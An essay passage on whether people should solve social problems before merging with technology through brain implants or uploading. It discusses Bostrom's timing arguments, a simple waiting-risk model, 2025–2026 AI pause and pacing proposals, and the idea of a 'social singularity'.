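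A third argument for going ahead is that people might never declare the problems solved. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water and thinks "not today" each time. A society could do the same even if nobody changed their mind. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, waiting a few more decades will suit them, and later it will suit their successors too. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single country or international body controlled the timing.

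### What haste costs

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Railway tracks are a simple example. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the United States had more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. After that, a railway that preferred another width would have had to replace its track and trains. A slightly narrow railway does little harm, but a standard for brain data could matter a great deal. If the first successful implant sends every signal to the manufacturer's servers, hospitals and software companies will build around that arrangement, and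 a later law requiring the data to stay inside the device would face an industry that depends on sending it out.

That is a good argument for settling some questions early. The other half of the dilemma weakens the case for settling everything first, because early on people don't know which rules to write. Amodei (2026) says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that good AI policies were hard to design, even for people who wanted them, because nobody knew exactly what form AI's effects would take. Implants have the same problem. How much losing one can hurt became clear only through the experience of patients such as Rita Leggett.

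Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct rather than trying to predict better, so that mistakes would do less harm once people found them. For implants, that could mean devices that surgeons can remove safely and data that users can take to another company.

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is also about what should come first, but it requires much less than moral progress. Under it, people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. A company following this principle would learn to write memories back into a brain before selling a service that lets the original memories fade.

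The same research often produces both the protection and the danger. A decoder has to recognize a user's inner speech in order to ignore it, and a decoder that can recognize it can also record it. Uploading raises a similar problem. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for a group reading Bostrom's 2014 book, lists reasons for and against promoting brain emulation, the technology that uploading would need. Someone who doubts that people will learn to control AI has more reason to promote emulation, but someone who worries about "neuromorphic" AI has less, because research on copying brains, even if meant to help people upload, might first produce machines that use the brain's methods without containing anybody's mind.

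### A ten-year wait

A simple model shows what the two sides have to weigh. Let *p*(0) be the chance of a good outcome if people go ahead now, and *p*(*T*) the chance if they go ahead after *T* years of preparation. Each year of waiting carries a risk, *h*, of some other disaster that ends the chance altogether. Waiting pays if

*p*(*T*) × (1 − *h*)^*T* > *p*(0)

Suppose ten years of work would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of surviving the wait and then succeeding is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72, so waiting is better. At 3 percent, the chance is about 0.59, so waiting is slightly worse. The break-even risk is about 2.8 percent a year.

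People could also wait more or less than ten years. The table assumes that the chance of failure keeps halving every decade, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1.

| Yearly risk of waiting | Chance of success after ten years | Best length of wait | Chance of success after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.79 | 48 years | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.72 | 17 years | 0.74 |
| 2.5% | 0.62 | 6 years | 0.63 |
| 3% | 0.59 | 4 years | 0.62 |
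| 5% | 0.48 | No wait | 0.60 |

At a yearly risk of 3 percent, a ten-year wait is a mistake, but a four-year wait still helps a little. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the table helps explain why sensible people disagree, and why they could do so even if they agreed about every fact. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years gives an average person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might wait about six years. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would count only disasters that could end it. If the yearly risk of those is 0.1 percent, the best wait is 48 years.

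Age matters for the same reason. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, while a healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1 percent chance. Even a purely selfish 20-year-old would find 48 years too long to wait, because their risk will rise with age, but the 80-year-old has much less reason to be patient. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early date. When a comfortable person recommends patience, the harm of waiting falls partly on others.

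Even the longest wait in the table, 48 years, leaves a risk of about 1.4 percent. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, made a similar calculation and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow progress on safety favor a short wait. If people learn quickly, they don't need long, and if they learn almost nothing, they gain little by waiting. This counts against waiting for a general improvement in human character, which has been slow at best, but much less against waiting for a particular surgical technique or a law on brain data.

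In this simple model, the outcome is either good or bad, and the lives people lead while they wait have no value. The model also keeps the yearly risk fixed, although solving human problems could lower it. If ten years of diplomacy made war less likely and cut the yearly risk from 3 percent to 2, the chance of success after the wait would be 0.65 instead of 0.59, and waiting would be the better choice. This is probably the best argument for working on human problems first, since peace is useful even if the merging never happens.

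The model assumes, however, that people would use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI could backfire. Work might move to secret military programs or to countries that refuse to cooperate. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so AI could jump ahead when it ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they needed it.

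Finally, the model has a single launch date, chosen by one person. Merging could come in many steps, some of them reversible, and thousands of companies, governments and customers would choose when to take them.

### Who could make everyone wait?

Bublitz and colleagues want a moratorium on selling non-medical implants, but most of the recent debate about whether to wait concerns AI in general rather than merging humans with a network. That debate is still the best available evidence on whether competitors can agree to put safety or consent first.

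In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signers. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

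This is one of the clearest demands for putting people first, because its second condition would require public consent in addition to good engineering. Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether they would be met if scientists at the companies disagreed with scientists outside them, or if public support were strong in one country and weak in another.

The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. In it, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes further than the poll, because some of the 95 percent may be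 undecided or may want a race with rules. A later AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), also found 64 percent on the cautious side, and only 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. These polls don't measure opinion on merging, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still want a brain implant, perhaps even for that reason.

Many people who build AI also want the option to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including the head of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have about as much influence over the pace of AI development as anyone. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and legal tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. It did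 not call for a slowdown yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might prefer a slower race, but each would fear losing if it slowed down while the others did not.

One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying that year's weak models to understand later ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Bostrom, who summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", similarly expects researchers to learn most about safety once they can examine the actual system.

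In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the most advanced models could progress. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

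David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules that should restrain it, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favors regulation but objects to letting Amodei decide on it, and points out that his company is currently ahead of its competitors. Limiting the speed of AI development can benefit the leading company, but it also stops that company from extending its lead, and a rule can be good even if the person proposing it would profit. Sacks's charge would be more serious if Anthropic wrote the tests itself, or if only the richest companies could afford to take them.

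In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman instead propose limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before each increase in AI's abilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as methods of control improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

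That last condition brings the debate about AI closest to the idea of merging. If implants made people more intelligent, more advanced AI would be permitted. Better schools would have the same effect, so the proposal doesn't depend on implants. However, it would give every AI company a reason to exaggerate how intelligent its customers had become.

So far these efforts have produced smaller steps but no shared limit. Anthropic has let independent evaluators into the company, and Amodei welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but neither step stops anyone from building a stronger model.

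Implants are easier to hold back than AI. Medical regulators can already stop a company from selling a device until its trials are finished, and surgeons who ignore them risk losing their licenses. A customer could fly to a country with looser rules, but that is harder than downloading an AI app. Regulators mostly check whether a device is safe and works as promised, so they would need new powers to address data, maintenance or the right to leave the network.

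### Society may react first

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in his August 2026 paper that society could react to the technological singularity before it arrives, whereas discussions of order usually assume that the reaction comes afterward. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society behaves because people expect the technological singularity, whether or not it ever arrives.

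A bank run works in a similar way. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A belief can also prevent the expected outcome, since people who expect machines to take over might restrict AI so severely that a takeover becomes impossible. Jedlička therefore criticizes forecasts in which people slowly lose control to AI and hardly anybody fights back. He expects some people to defend AI because their jobs or companions depend on it, and others to organize against it because they have lost work or freedom.

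A reaction against AI counts as a social singularity only if it becomes strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. By that standard, the letters and polls of 2025 and 2026 look like early signs at most, since the companies are still releasing stronger models. Jedlička gives no measure of how much redirection is enough, so people could disagree about whether a social singularity had happened even afterward. Only some of his historical examples show such redirection. English textile workers, for instance, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but the factories kept the machines.

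His paper is about AI, but the idea makes it harder to solve human problems before merging, because the period before the technology arrived would not be calm. Parents who expect schools full of enhanced children might start competing years before anyone sells an enhancement, and workers might strike over implants that don't exist. Fear of the technology could create new human problems faster than people solve the old ones. That fear could also give people a reason to act in time, which distant dangers rarely do.

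### Three rules

The strictest rule would require people to solve all the human problems before merging. As long as people followed it, they would avoid every harm that merging might do. But the wait might never end, and everyone who could have benefited would miss out. The rule would also need worldwide enforcement, and Bostrom warns that the system for enforcing a global ban on AI could lead toward a totalitarian state.

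The opposite rule is to proceed and repair the damage. People followed it with phones and social media, and it is now the only option for the loosest kind of merging, because billions of people are already connected. The rule works when harm appears early and people can undo it. Even social media doesn't always meet these conditions, since X users who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts it had led them to. The rule would fail for a scan that destroys the brain, because nobody would be left to compensate.

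A middle position is to allow each step once it has passed tests set in advance. In Bostrom's most detailed model, the best plan is a policy of this kind rather than a fixed date. Developers go ahead sooner if the tests go well and keep working if they don't.

Tests are good at catching terrible systems but poor at telling fairly safe ones from fairly dangerous ones. Bostrom assumes that a system with a 10 percent chance of disaster passes any one test 90 percent of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass five tests in a row 59 percent of the time. A system twice as dangerous would still pass all five 33 percent of the time, while one with an 80 percent chance of disaster would do so only about once in 3,000 attempts. Tests are also useless if the people in charge go ahead regardless of the result.

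For merging, some tests would concern people and institutions as well as devices. Before a company could sell an implant to healthy customers, outside inspectors could check which data left the body and whether the company had set aside money for maintenance. Surgeons could show that volunteers recovered after removal. Tests that were impossible to pass would have the same effect as the strictest rule, while tests that were too easy would let companies proceed with little assurance that things would go well.

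This rule requires solving only those human problems first that a particular step would make worse or permanent. A man who can't speak should not have to wait for world peace to get a speech implant, but a company that wants to let Mara's original memories fade should first have to prove that it can restore them.
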